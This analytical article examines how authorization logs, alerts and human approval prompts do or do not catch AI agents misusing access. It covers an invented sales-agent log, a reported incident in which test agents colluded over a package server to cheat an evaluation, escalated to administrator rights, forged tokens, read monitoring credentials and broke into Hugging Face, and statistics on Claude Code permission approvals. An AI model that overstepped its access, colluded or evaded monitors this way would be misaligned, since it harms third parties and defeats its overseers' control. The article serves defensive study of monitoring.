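14:06:12  auth server   request: sales.read sales.comment
14:06:40  auth server   employee accepts
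14:06:41  sales server  comment posted
14:09:02  sales server  403, needs sales.export
14:09:04  auth server   request: sales.read sales.comment sales.export
14:09:30  auth server   employee declines
14:10:15  sales server  403, needs sales.export
14:10:17  auth server   request: sales.read sales.comment sales.export
14:10:31  auth server   employee declines
14:11:20  agent log     search of settings files for API tokens
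14:11:21  monitor       alert: credential search after declined scope
```

The first refusal needs no response because the client requested only the scope the server had named, the task called for a comment, and the agent used the permission one second after getting it.

The request at 14:09:04 also adds only the scope the server had named, so it passes the test for excess scope. It fits the task less well, since nobody asked for an export. The agent may have been trying to attach a spreadsheet. The employee can judge better than a monitor whether the task calls for an export, and she declines the request.

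At 14:10:17 the client repeats the request. It may not have saved her answer, so marking the session for review is enough. The search for tokens a minute later is more serious, because the agent is now looking for another way to get access after the employee has refused twice. The alert comes 2 minutes and 19 seconds after the first refused export. Someone should stop the run and check whether anybody has used the credentials in those files.

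The sales server's log alone would show three refusals in about four minutes and give a monitor no reason to rank the last above the first. The authorization server's log alone would show one acceptance and two declines. If the agent had found a backup program's token and used it to export the records, the sales server would have logged a successful export by the backup program.

### Whether staged permission is worth the prompts

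One reason to start with a narrow scope is that it limits what someone can do with a stolen token. Someone who steals a token at 14:05 in this session can read sales records but can't comment on them or export them. According to MCP's security guidance, a single all-purpose scope also hides what the user intended for each operation, and revoking it disrupts everything the agent does. The guidance also warns that users may decline a consent screen that lists too many permissions.

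The objection to step-up authorization is that it gives people more to approve. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes how MCP applications commonly let a user approve a tool call once or choose "Always Allow". Repeated prompts encourage blind approval and lead users to grant blanket permission, which can give the agent more access than they intended. Wang and colleagues say that one coding task can trigger dozens of prompts. But those prompts were for individual actions, while one step-up approval may cover many, so the burden should be smaller.

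The size of the reduction depends on how long the permission lasts. If the sales agent kept its grants between runs, the read-only start would need only four prompts over all 100 runs, one for each scope, but every run after the first export would have export rights. If each grant ended with its run, the count would return to 152 prompts. No setting gives a team both expiring grants and fewer prompts.

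A reasonable compromise is to include common, low-risk permissions in the first grant and leave rare, dangerous ones for step-up. In the illustration, starting with read and comment adds 12 prompts over 100 runs instead of 52, and only two of the 12 are for exports. A policy could also approve routine edits automatically, leaving only the two export prompts beyond the initial consents. The team would first need to measure how often its agent uses each permission, because the saving depends on comments being common and exports being rare.

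## Credential alerts in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Unlike the sales agent, which asked for the permission it lacked, agents that OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026 took permissions without asking. They gained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's own servers, found other people's credentials on the public internet, and used them to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Monitoring at both companies picked up signs of the agents' activity. OpenAI staff investigated an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

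The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it in isolated environments without direct internet access, and switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking so it could measure their full ability. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They could install software from Artifactory, a package server inside OpenAI's research environment, and they discovered they could also leave each other messages there. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed in these messages.

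METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's belief that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the test. METR largely agrees, but thinks the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers.

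The account of OpenAI's alerts comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which has an interest in how its response looks. METR reviewed what the agents did and wrote, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response.

### From the first renewal to the last alert

| Date | What the records showed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | A token renewal returned administrator rights, and agents created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes | OpenAI reports no response that day |
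| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep, which is a search for services that accept connections | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but did not stop the run |
| 5 July | Staff restoring Artifactory after an outage found a persistent user that nobody had authorized | They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related calls linked to Artifactory's roles | Staff investigated and began stopping the runs that afternoon |
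| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among the agents' files | Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and recognised the link to Hugging Face |

The intrusion at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, between the last two alerts.

The renewal on 26 June happened on OpenAI's own server. An agent used a genuine refresh token with ordinary access, but a previously unknown flaw made Artifactory return a validly signed administrator token. The scope check on renewals described earlier could have caught this. The agents created the first administrator account 13 minutes after the renewal, so only a response within that time could have prevented it. Almost nine days passed before anybody found the compromise.

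The staff who investigated the port sweep on 27 June connected it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. They may have reasoned that port sweeps are ordinary behaviour in a test of hacking skill, so an alert about one is usually a false alarm. But they already knew which server the agents were using, and its list of accounts would have shown two administrator accounts created the evening before.

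Staff found the unauthorized user on 5 July while restoring Artifactory, which had stopped working because the agents sent it too much traffic. If the agents had made fewer requests, they might have kept their access longer.

OpenAI then removed the shared credential described below, blocked the flawed part of the server and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May.

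### One credential for many agents

Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same Artifactory credential, by design. This invented log shows what a server might record when agents share an account:

```text
time      account        action          result
20:14:50  shared-reader  fetch package   success
20:14:52  shared-reader  write file      success
20:15:03  shared-reader  renew token     success
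20:15:04  shared-reader  fetch package   success
```

These entries could have come from four agents or from one. If the renewal is the one that returned administrator rights, an analyst can learn the time and the account from the log, but not which agent acted. OpenAI confirms that the workloads shared a credential. The claim that this hid which agent had acted is an inference from how such logs work. Each run had its own container, so a team that also logged the source of each request might have been able to trace the request to an agent.

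Sharing a credential also hides unusual behaviour in the totals. Suppose 999 agents on a shared account make 100 requests each, and the server refuses none of them. Another agent on the account makes 300 requests, and the server refuses 200. That agent's refusal rate is 67 percent, which should start an investigation. The account's rate is 0.2 percent, which looks like a few expired tokens. A baseline for the account would have the same weakness because it would average a thousand agents working on different tasks.

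Revoking a shared credential cuts off every workload that uses it. A team that suspects one agent must therefore either stop all of those workloads or leave the agent connected, and it may well wait for stronger evidence.

The investigators had to identify agents by other means. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs and a copy of the message board, where the agents signed with names they had chosen. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned that it was a name only on its third visit to OpenAI. A chosen name is also weak evidence of who wrote a message, because another agent could sign with the same name.

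Removing the shared credential on 6 July blocked one route to administrator rights, but it didn't give each agent an identity. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says the new message board of 8 July used a part of Artifactory that required no login. The next day, Artifactory issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year. A token that lasts that long will almost certainly outlive the task, and if it has no named owner, nobody is likely to notice that it is stale.

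If each agent had had its own credentials, staff could have seen in the log which agent wrote each message and cut off the most active agents first. Separate credentials would not have prevented the message board, though. METR notes that Artifactory doesn't isolate its users from one another, and that the agents could post with only the permissions they needed to install packages.

On 10 July, one of the agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July, agents posted credentials from Hugging Face's own servers. Any agent that read the board could then act as one of those users or servers. One agent used a server's credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Hugging Face's log would presumably have recorded the server as the reader.

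### The requests that servers refused

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is a technical timeline of the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, it covers roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, most of them on a single day. The share of failed actions in such a log can't serve as a refusal rate, because an action can also fail when a command contains a mistake or a server is down.

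OpenAI's report describes a few specific refusals and failures:

| Date | What agents tried | Result | What worked instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | To reach three outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory | HTTP 400 | Another attempt, about 35 hours later |
| 9 July | To reach the internet directly from a test environment | OpenAI's network controls denied it | A route through Artifactory |
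| 9 July or later | To turn anonymous access into administrator rights | The attempts failed | A different flaw, on 13 July |
| 11 July or later | To list resources and read secrets across a Hugging Face cluster, using one server's credentials | Hugging Face's systems denied it | Other credentials with wider permissions |

The three errors on 6 July were 400s, which normally mean that something is wrong with the request itself, so a count of 401 and 403 responses would have missed them. They were few enough to read individually, and may still have been the best early warning after the rebuild. OpenAI had just restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do, and within 12 hours somebody was trying to reach outside addresses through it.

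The denial at Hugging Face most closely resembles OAuth's `insufficient_scope` refusal. The credential was valid, but it let the agent read information about only one server, not the rest of the cluster. The denial would also have made a good alert, because a server's routine work changes much less than an agent's, and a sudden request for secrets across the whole cluster is well outside a server's baseline.

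Checking what an agent does after it is refused access works less well when agents cooperate. The refused agent can post what it has learned and stop, which looks like good behaviour in its own log. Another agent can then continue with a different credential. To connect the two, a monitor has to track requests for each resource as well as each agent's actions, and look for cases where one account is refused and another then succeeds.

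Some of the agents' access requests followed the normal procedure. On 26 May, agents applied for access to two Hugging Face datasets whose owners approve each user, and METR says agents made similar requests on 10 July. If the agents used leaked tokens to apply, the dataset's owner would have seen a request from a real person's account, with nothing to show that an agent had written it.

### Hugging Face's alert and the weekend

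Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the intrusion by correlating signals, and that its system uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms when real attacks are rare. The disclosure doesn't say which signals the system combined, when it combined them, or how long it was before a person saw the result.

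The timing suggests that people responded slowly. OpenAI dates the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server to 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and says they went from one server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The last action in Hugging Face's timeline came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze. That is 46 hours after the first command.

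Hugging Face lists among its fixes a change that "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". This implies that its earlier alerts did not reliably reach anyone that quickly, at least at weekends, although the company doesn't say so. Weekend cover matters because agents keep working when staff are off. All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a Saturday or a Sunday.

Hugging Face then tried to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and trace what had happened and which credentials were involved. It started with commercial models, but they blocked the material because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own servers, and says that it did in hours what would usually take days. Other security teams could test in advance whether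 their chosen model will process such a log.

Neither company knew at first that they were investigating the same agents. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day (16 July in Willison's timeline) as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack.

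That match connected the two investigations. Hugging Face also reported that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its evidence. Neither company could have made the connection as easily from refused requests, because the stolen credentials had worked. The useful records were lists of the credentials the agents held and the ones Hugging Face had revoked. Companies can compare such lists without exchanging working credentials, for example by using token identifiers.

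### No record, no understanding or no action

A team can miss an intrusion because the event leaves no record, because nobody recognises what the record means, or because the right people receive an alert but do too little or act too late. These failures need different remedies, so it helps to classify each episode by the one that mattered most.

| Episode | Main failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal on 26 June | Record not understood | OpenAI could later date the renewal to the minute, but reports no alert at the time |
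| Port sweep on 27 June | Alert not acted on | Staff found the source and let the run continue |
| Unauthorized user on 5 July | Record not understood | Staff removed the access, but leaders did not recognise that agents were cooperating |
| Correlated signals at Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Alert not acted on promptly | The paging fix implies a delay |
| Identity-related calls on 19 July | No record | Agents could make administrator tokens that the server had never issued |
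| Link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Record not understood | Each company had part of the evidence |

The alert listed for 19 July worked, but there was a gap in monitoring earlier in the intrusion. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens and used it to make an administrator token, which the server accepted. A server normally logs each token it issues, but it had not issued this one. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and made another token. OpenAI doesn't say whether either token set off the alert.

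A team could look for such tokens by checking every administrator token in use against the record of issued tokens. A token with no matching record would point to a forgery or a gap in the log. The signing key had to be replaced, because anyone who had it could make new administrator credentials even if the agents' accounts were deleted.

Other assignments are debatable, including that of 5 July. Staff understood that an intruder had exploited a flaw in a server, and they acted on that understanding by repairing the server. The agents that had found the flaw, or others like them, went on looking for another. Because the evaluations resumed on 7 July, the 5 July event could instead be counted as an alert that staff acted on too weakly.

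More logging would have addressed only one of the six episodes. Faster paging might have helped at Hugging Face, but not on 27 June, when staff had already looked into the alert. The three records that nobody understood needed a rule or a person to connect facts already in the logs, for example to catch a renewal that returns more than its original grant.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's plan includes measures against each of these failures. The company is setting a common minimum level of monitoring for its research environments, including monitoring of identity and access events, and adding sensors that look for privilege escalation on individual machines. It is also adding decoys to catch intruders. These should produce few false alarms because legitimate programs have no reason to access them. New rules will define which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorized cooperation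 between agents, and who can decide to stop a run. The plan doesn't mention giving each agent its own identity, so agents may still be hard to tell apart in an authorization log.

The largest change is that OpenAI is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to its training runs and evaluations. In this kind of monitoring, software reads a model's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued by default because nobody saw a need to stop it.

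The events of 19 July show how much a faster pause could be worth:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
| 16:48 | An agent creates another administrator account |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

If the new time limits had applied to this alert and staff had met both, a pause would have come by 13:03, 1 hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. The actual response began 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

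OpenAI estimates in retrospect that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate doesn't include a false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal when a single experiment can involve tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI also says that hindsight helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour in past runs. If the same work improved the monitor, this incident is an easy test of it, because OpenAI learned what to look for from the incident itself.

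The estimate is for a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning, so it doesn't show that alerts on tokens or refusals would have come sooner. It also assumes the people paged would have stopped the test. A page one or two days before the breach would still have come well after the alert of 27 June, so the benefit depends on the new rule about pausing as much as on the monitor.

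## What Claude Code's 97 percent approval rate shows

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had one alert to judge and time to investigate it, whereas a coding agent's user may have to judge hundreds of requests a day, often in the middle of other work. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs most commands or changes files. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 percent of these prompts, and took this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be right, but the approval rate would be almost the same if users read every prompt in full.

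### The production figures

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as evidence that people review plans more carefully. But people are more likely to want changes to a plan than to a single command, so someone equally attentive to both could produce both figures. For example, if 40 percent of plans need a change, and a user rejects 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, she rejects 39 percent of plans. If one permission prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and she rejects 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 2.9 percent of the safe ones, she rejects about 3 percent of prompts. Her two rejection rates differ mainly because plans need changes much more often than commands are dangerous.

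In March, Anthropic had put the acceptance rate at 93 percent. The two figures can't safely be treated as a trend, because neither article gives the period, the number of prompts or the method of counting. One might be an average over prompts and the other an average over users, for example. If the figures are comparable, the rejection rate fell from 7 percent to 3 percent in five months, but the reason may just be that newer models made fewer requests that users didn't want. Both articles also promote auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, and a high approval rate strengthens the case for it.

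### Why attention barely changes the rate

The approval rate depends on three quantities:

```text
approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f

p   share of requests that are dangerous
d   share of dangerous requests that the reviewer rejects
f   share of safe requests that the reviewer rejects
```

The dangerous requests that the reviewer rejects make up p × d of the total, and the safe ones she rejects make up (1 − p) × f. She approves everything else. People may reject a safe request because, for example, they prefer another tool or want to explain something first.

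Nobody has published p, d or f for Claude Code, so the values here are illustrative. Let p be 0.1 percent and f be 2.9 percent, and compare two reviewers who each see 10,000 requests:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% | 9 of 10 | 290 of 9,990 | 97.01% |
| Catches 10% | 1 of 10 | 290 of 9,990 | 97.09% |

The first reviewer approves one dangerous request and the second approves nine, yet their approval rates differ by only 0.08 percentage points. Even a reviewer who caught every dangerous request and one who caught none would differ by only 0.1 points, because that difference always equals p, the share of requests that are dangerous. A person who rejected 3 percent of requests at random, without reading them, would also have an approval rate of 97 percent.

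A standard calculation gives the number of prompts needed to tell the two reviewers apart. It allows a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and requires an 80 percent chance of finding the real one (the test's power). With a₁ and a₂ as the two approval rates:

```text
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²
  ≈ 7.85 × 0.0572 / 0.0008²
  ≈ 700,000 prompts per group
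```

A developer who answered 100 prompts a day, 250 days a year, would need 28 years to reach that number. Anthropic may well have enough prompts, but more data wouldn't settle the matter, because the calculation assumes that both groups reject safe requests at the same rate. The two approval rates would be equal if the careless reviewer rejected 2.98 percent of safe requests instead of 2.9 percent, and two people's habits could easily differ by that much.

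The approval rate becomes much more useful where dangerous requests are common. With f still at 2.9 percent:

| Dangerous share of requests | Approval rate if the reviewer catches 90% | Approval rate if the reviewer catches 10% | Prompts needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.01% | 97.09% | 700,000 |
| 1% | 96.23% | 97.03% | 8,000 |
| 10% | 88.39% | 96.39% | 170 |

Suppose a monitoring tool marks 100 of every 10,000 requests as high risk, including all ten dangerous ones. Then 10 percent of the marked requests are dangerous. The team needs 170 marked requests per group, which it would collect from about 17,000 requests. A real tool would miss some dangerous requests, so the team would need more, but still far fewer than 700,000.

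The same effect will make later figures from Claude Code hard to compare with the 97 percent. Since 14 August, new sessions on several plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. The classifier lets most actions through, so the requests that still reach a person are probably riskier on average. The approval rate for those requests could fall even if users don't become more careful.

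### Records that reveal more about attention

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for banks to document what their agents may do and who checks them. Under this scheme, a bank can't claim that a person approves every material action just because the software is set up that way. The approval log has to show that reviewers take time over requests, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. If the log shows that reviewers consistently accept requests by reflex, the deployment moves to a more autonomous class, in which the agent handles the whole task and a person steps in only when it asks for help.

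This rule is sensible, but each record a bank might use can be misleading. The table adds two comparisons to those Hsu and colleagues suggest: the change over a session and the agreement between reviewers.

| Record | Pattern that suggests blind approval | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time against length of request | Long requests take no longer to approve than short ones | The person has seen these commands many times |
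| Rejection by risk class | The person rejects deletions no more often than test runs | The agent works on disposable data |
| Change over a session | Answers get faster and rejections rarer | Later requests repeat earlier ones |
| Edits | The person never changes a request | The prompt offers only yes or no |
| Agreement between reviewers | A second person rejects what the first accepted | The second person doesn't know the task |

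A person who reads four words a second would take 15 seconds to read a 60-word command. If she usually approves such commands within one second, she isn't reading them in full. She may recognise them, though, so the team should look only at commands she hasn't seen before.

Slow answers are weaker evidence of care, because the measured time includes any time the reviewer spends away from her desk. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The median time from opening to review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. But comments per review fell by 22 percent between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth. Yu and colleagues' best explanation is that the requests waited longer in a queue while people spent less time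 inspecting them.

A short request can also leave a lot to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. Of the 290 incident reports the paper examines, 31 involved prompts with too little information for the user to make an informed decision, so reading them more slowly would not have helped much.

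People seem to vary their attention with the risk, though not by much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action. 21 percent said they often approved, without close review, requests to read secrets or other sensitive files, and 36 percent said the same of requests to access the internet, outside services or connected tools. Overall, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of the seven types this way. The developers were reporting their own habits, so the true figures may well be higher.

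Two results from the survey also suggest that how closely someone reviews an agent's actions is hard to guess from other facts about them. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 percent) than those who knew of none (43 percent). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

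A risk class also has to account for where the agent is working. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that permission decisions depend on the environment and the task as well as the action. A person might reasonably accept every deletion in a temporary test environment and reject the same command in production. If the log puts both in one class called "deletions", her rejection rate will mostly reflect how often the agent worked in each environment.

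In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. A production log can't show this decline directly because nobody has labelled the dangerous requests. It can show only that approvals become more frequent or faster, which has several possible causes.

Yu and colleagues faced this problem when they studied reviews of agents' code over several months. From the first tenth of people's reviews to the last, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent. (These rates are far below 97 percent partly because many reviews contain only comments.) Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same repositories, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have stopped paying attention to agents' code, been overloaded, or learned from experience that the code was usually good. Yu and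 colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But they did not measure the code's quality, and if it improved, some of the extra approval was justified.

An edit to a request is better evidence of attention than a click, since the person had to engage with the content to change it. But many prompts don't allow edits, so a user who wants a narrower command has to reject the request and type an instruction, and the log records a rejection. If the agent's next request is a corrected version of the first, the team could reasonably count the pair as an edit.

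A team can have two people review the same requests separately and then compare which ones they rejected. Their overall agreement is less informative because two people who each approve 97 percent of requests at random will still agree on about 94 percent of them (0.97² + 0.03²). If each rejects 300 of 10,000 requests at random, they will have only about nine rejections in common. An overlap of 150 would mean that both were responding to something in the requests, though they could still miss the same problems.

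Anthropic also examined outcomes in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. The manual figure is a sign that the prompts let some serious harm through. It can't be used to calculate the share of harmful requests that people catch, because the sample contains only flagged sessions and doesn't count the harmful requests that people rejected. The data are also limited because a model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual mode may do different work from those who choose auto mode.

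### Actions that never reach a prompt

An approval rate covers only the requests that somebody saw. Claude Code skips the prompt for actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and users can make it skip many more. They can write an allow-rule that approves a kind of command in advance, click "don't ask again", or start a session in bypass mode, which turns permission prompts off.

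Anthropic's figures suggest that all of this is common:

- In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- 62 percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

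Many of the allow-rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5 percent of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43 percent have one that covers interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who have a rule. The share of active users who have approved almost everything in advance is 48 percent in the first case and about 24 percent in the second.

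Choosing "Don't ask again" turns a single decision into a lasting rule, even though the user may not have thought it through. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or time pressure, so software shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Such a rule is also likely to stay in place, since few of the systems Wang and colleagues reviewed offer a way to narrow an agent's scope again.

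None of this needs to show up in the approval rate, because an action that runs without a prompt is missing from both the approvals and the total. A second measure, approval coverage, is designed to expose the gap:

```text
approval coverage = actions that received a human decision
                    / actions that required one
```

Suppose a company runs 100 sessions, and its policy requires a person to approve or reject 20 actions in each. People reject 3 percent of the requests they see.

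| Situation | Actions requiring a decision | Requests a person answered | Accepted | Approval rate | Approval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action leads to a prompt | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,940 | 97% | 100% |
| 25 sessions run in bypass mode | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,455 | 97% | 75% |
| Allow-rules also cover 40% of the remaining actions | 2,000 | 900 | 873 | 97% | 45% |

By the third row, more than half of the actions that needed a decision have run without one, and the approval rate hasn't moved.

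In practice, allow-rules might even lower the approval rate. The third row assumes that the rules cover a random selection of actions, but people mostly write rules for commands they always accept. If reviewers would have accepted all 600 actions covered by the rules, the 45 rejections all fall among the other 900 requests. The approval rate then drops to 95 percent, and the reviewers look more careful although they are making the same decisions on fewer actions. By this reasoning, the spread of allow-rules should have lowered Anthropic's approval rate between March and August. If the 93 and 97 percent figures measure the same thing, something else raised the rate by more than the rules lowered it.

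Anthropic's published figures can't be used to calculate a coverage rate, because they count users and sessions rather than actions. Some sessions in bypass mode also aren't cases of approval bypass, since a developer working alone on a toy project may have no rule that requires a decision. To measure coverage, a company has to list the actions that require a decision, independently of the software's settings. If it counts only the actions that led to a prompt, its coverage will be close to 100 percent no matter how many checks its staff have switched off.

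The company then needs a log that separates people's decisions from automatic ones. Claude Code can export its activity to an organisation's own monitoring system, according to Anthropic's documentation. The exported records include whether a request was accepted or rejected and where the decision came from, and Anthropic lists six sources:

| Recorded source | Probable meaning | Counts towards coverage? |
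|---|---|---|
| `config` | A setting or allow-rule decided | No |
| `hook` | A script that the organisation or user installed decided | No |
| `user_temporary` | The user accepted for now | Yes, for the action she saw |
| `user_permanent` | The user accepted and asked not to see the prompt again | Yes, but only the first time |
| `user_reject` | The user said no | Yes |
| `user_abort` | The user broke off without choosing | Doubtful |

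The meanings are inferred from the names, so a team should check them with a few harmless commands. In particular, it should check how the log labels later actions that run under a "don't ask again" choice. If they also appear as `user_permanent`, a simple count could record one user decision as hundreds.

Few teams seem ready to do this. Only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit what their agents do. Coverage is also a limited measure, because a blind approval raises it as much as a careful one and it doesn't measure whether the software obeyed a rejection. Overall coverage of 90 percent could still leave out every production change, so it makes sense to report coverage for each risk class.

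### Watching instead of approving

Low coverage doesn't have to mean that nobody is supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that experienced users supervise in a different way. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But interruptions rose too, from 5 percent of turns among newer users to about 9 percent among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

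Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives this some support, since 57 percent of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. If this explanation is right, the 97 percent reflects a way of working that many people leave behind as they gain experience, and requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

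The increase in interruptions has other possible causes, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. Claude Code also started everybody on manual approval by default, so part of the shift may only be people changing a default they never wanted. Turns may be longer when nobody has to approve each step, and a longer turn leaves more time to interrupt it. In a more sceptical heading for the same results, The Decoder wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Those users still left about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted.

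In the February study, people most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the reasons Anthropic lists, though the list isn't exhaustive. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and 34 percent because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. People who watch an agent do catch some dangers, but they mostly intervene to correct the quality of its work. A higher interruption rate is therefore stronger evidence that somebody is present than that they would notice a stolen credential or a deletion in the wrong place.

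Watching works best when mistakes can be undone. A user who sees an agent rewrite the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but stopping an agent after it has sent the customer list to a stranger is too late. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. The estimate relies on a model's classification of each action, and nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. If the estimate is roughly right, a company could let people watch most of the work and require approval only for irreversible actions, or about eight prompts for every 1,000 actions. People could spend more time on each prompt, and if dangerous requests are more common among them, the approval rate would also be better evidence of whether people were reading the requests.

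## Testing reviewers with a planted dangerous command

A team can measure a reviewer's attention more directly with a planted request, a harmless request made to look dangerous. The reviewer should always reject it, so the team knows whether the decision was right. Anthropic ran a test like this before making auto mode the default in Claude Code.

### What the testers and the classifier caught

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved. Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier on the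 same commands.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent) and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The classifier blocked 800 that the tester had approved, and testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
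| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the human rate runs from about 11.6 to 15.8 percent, so chance can't explain the gap.

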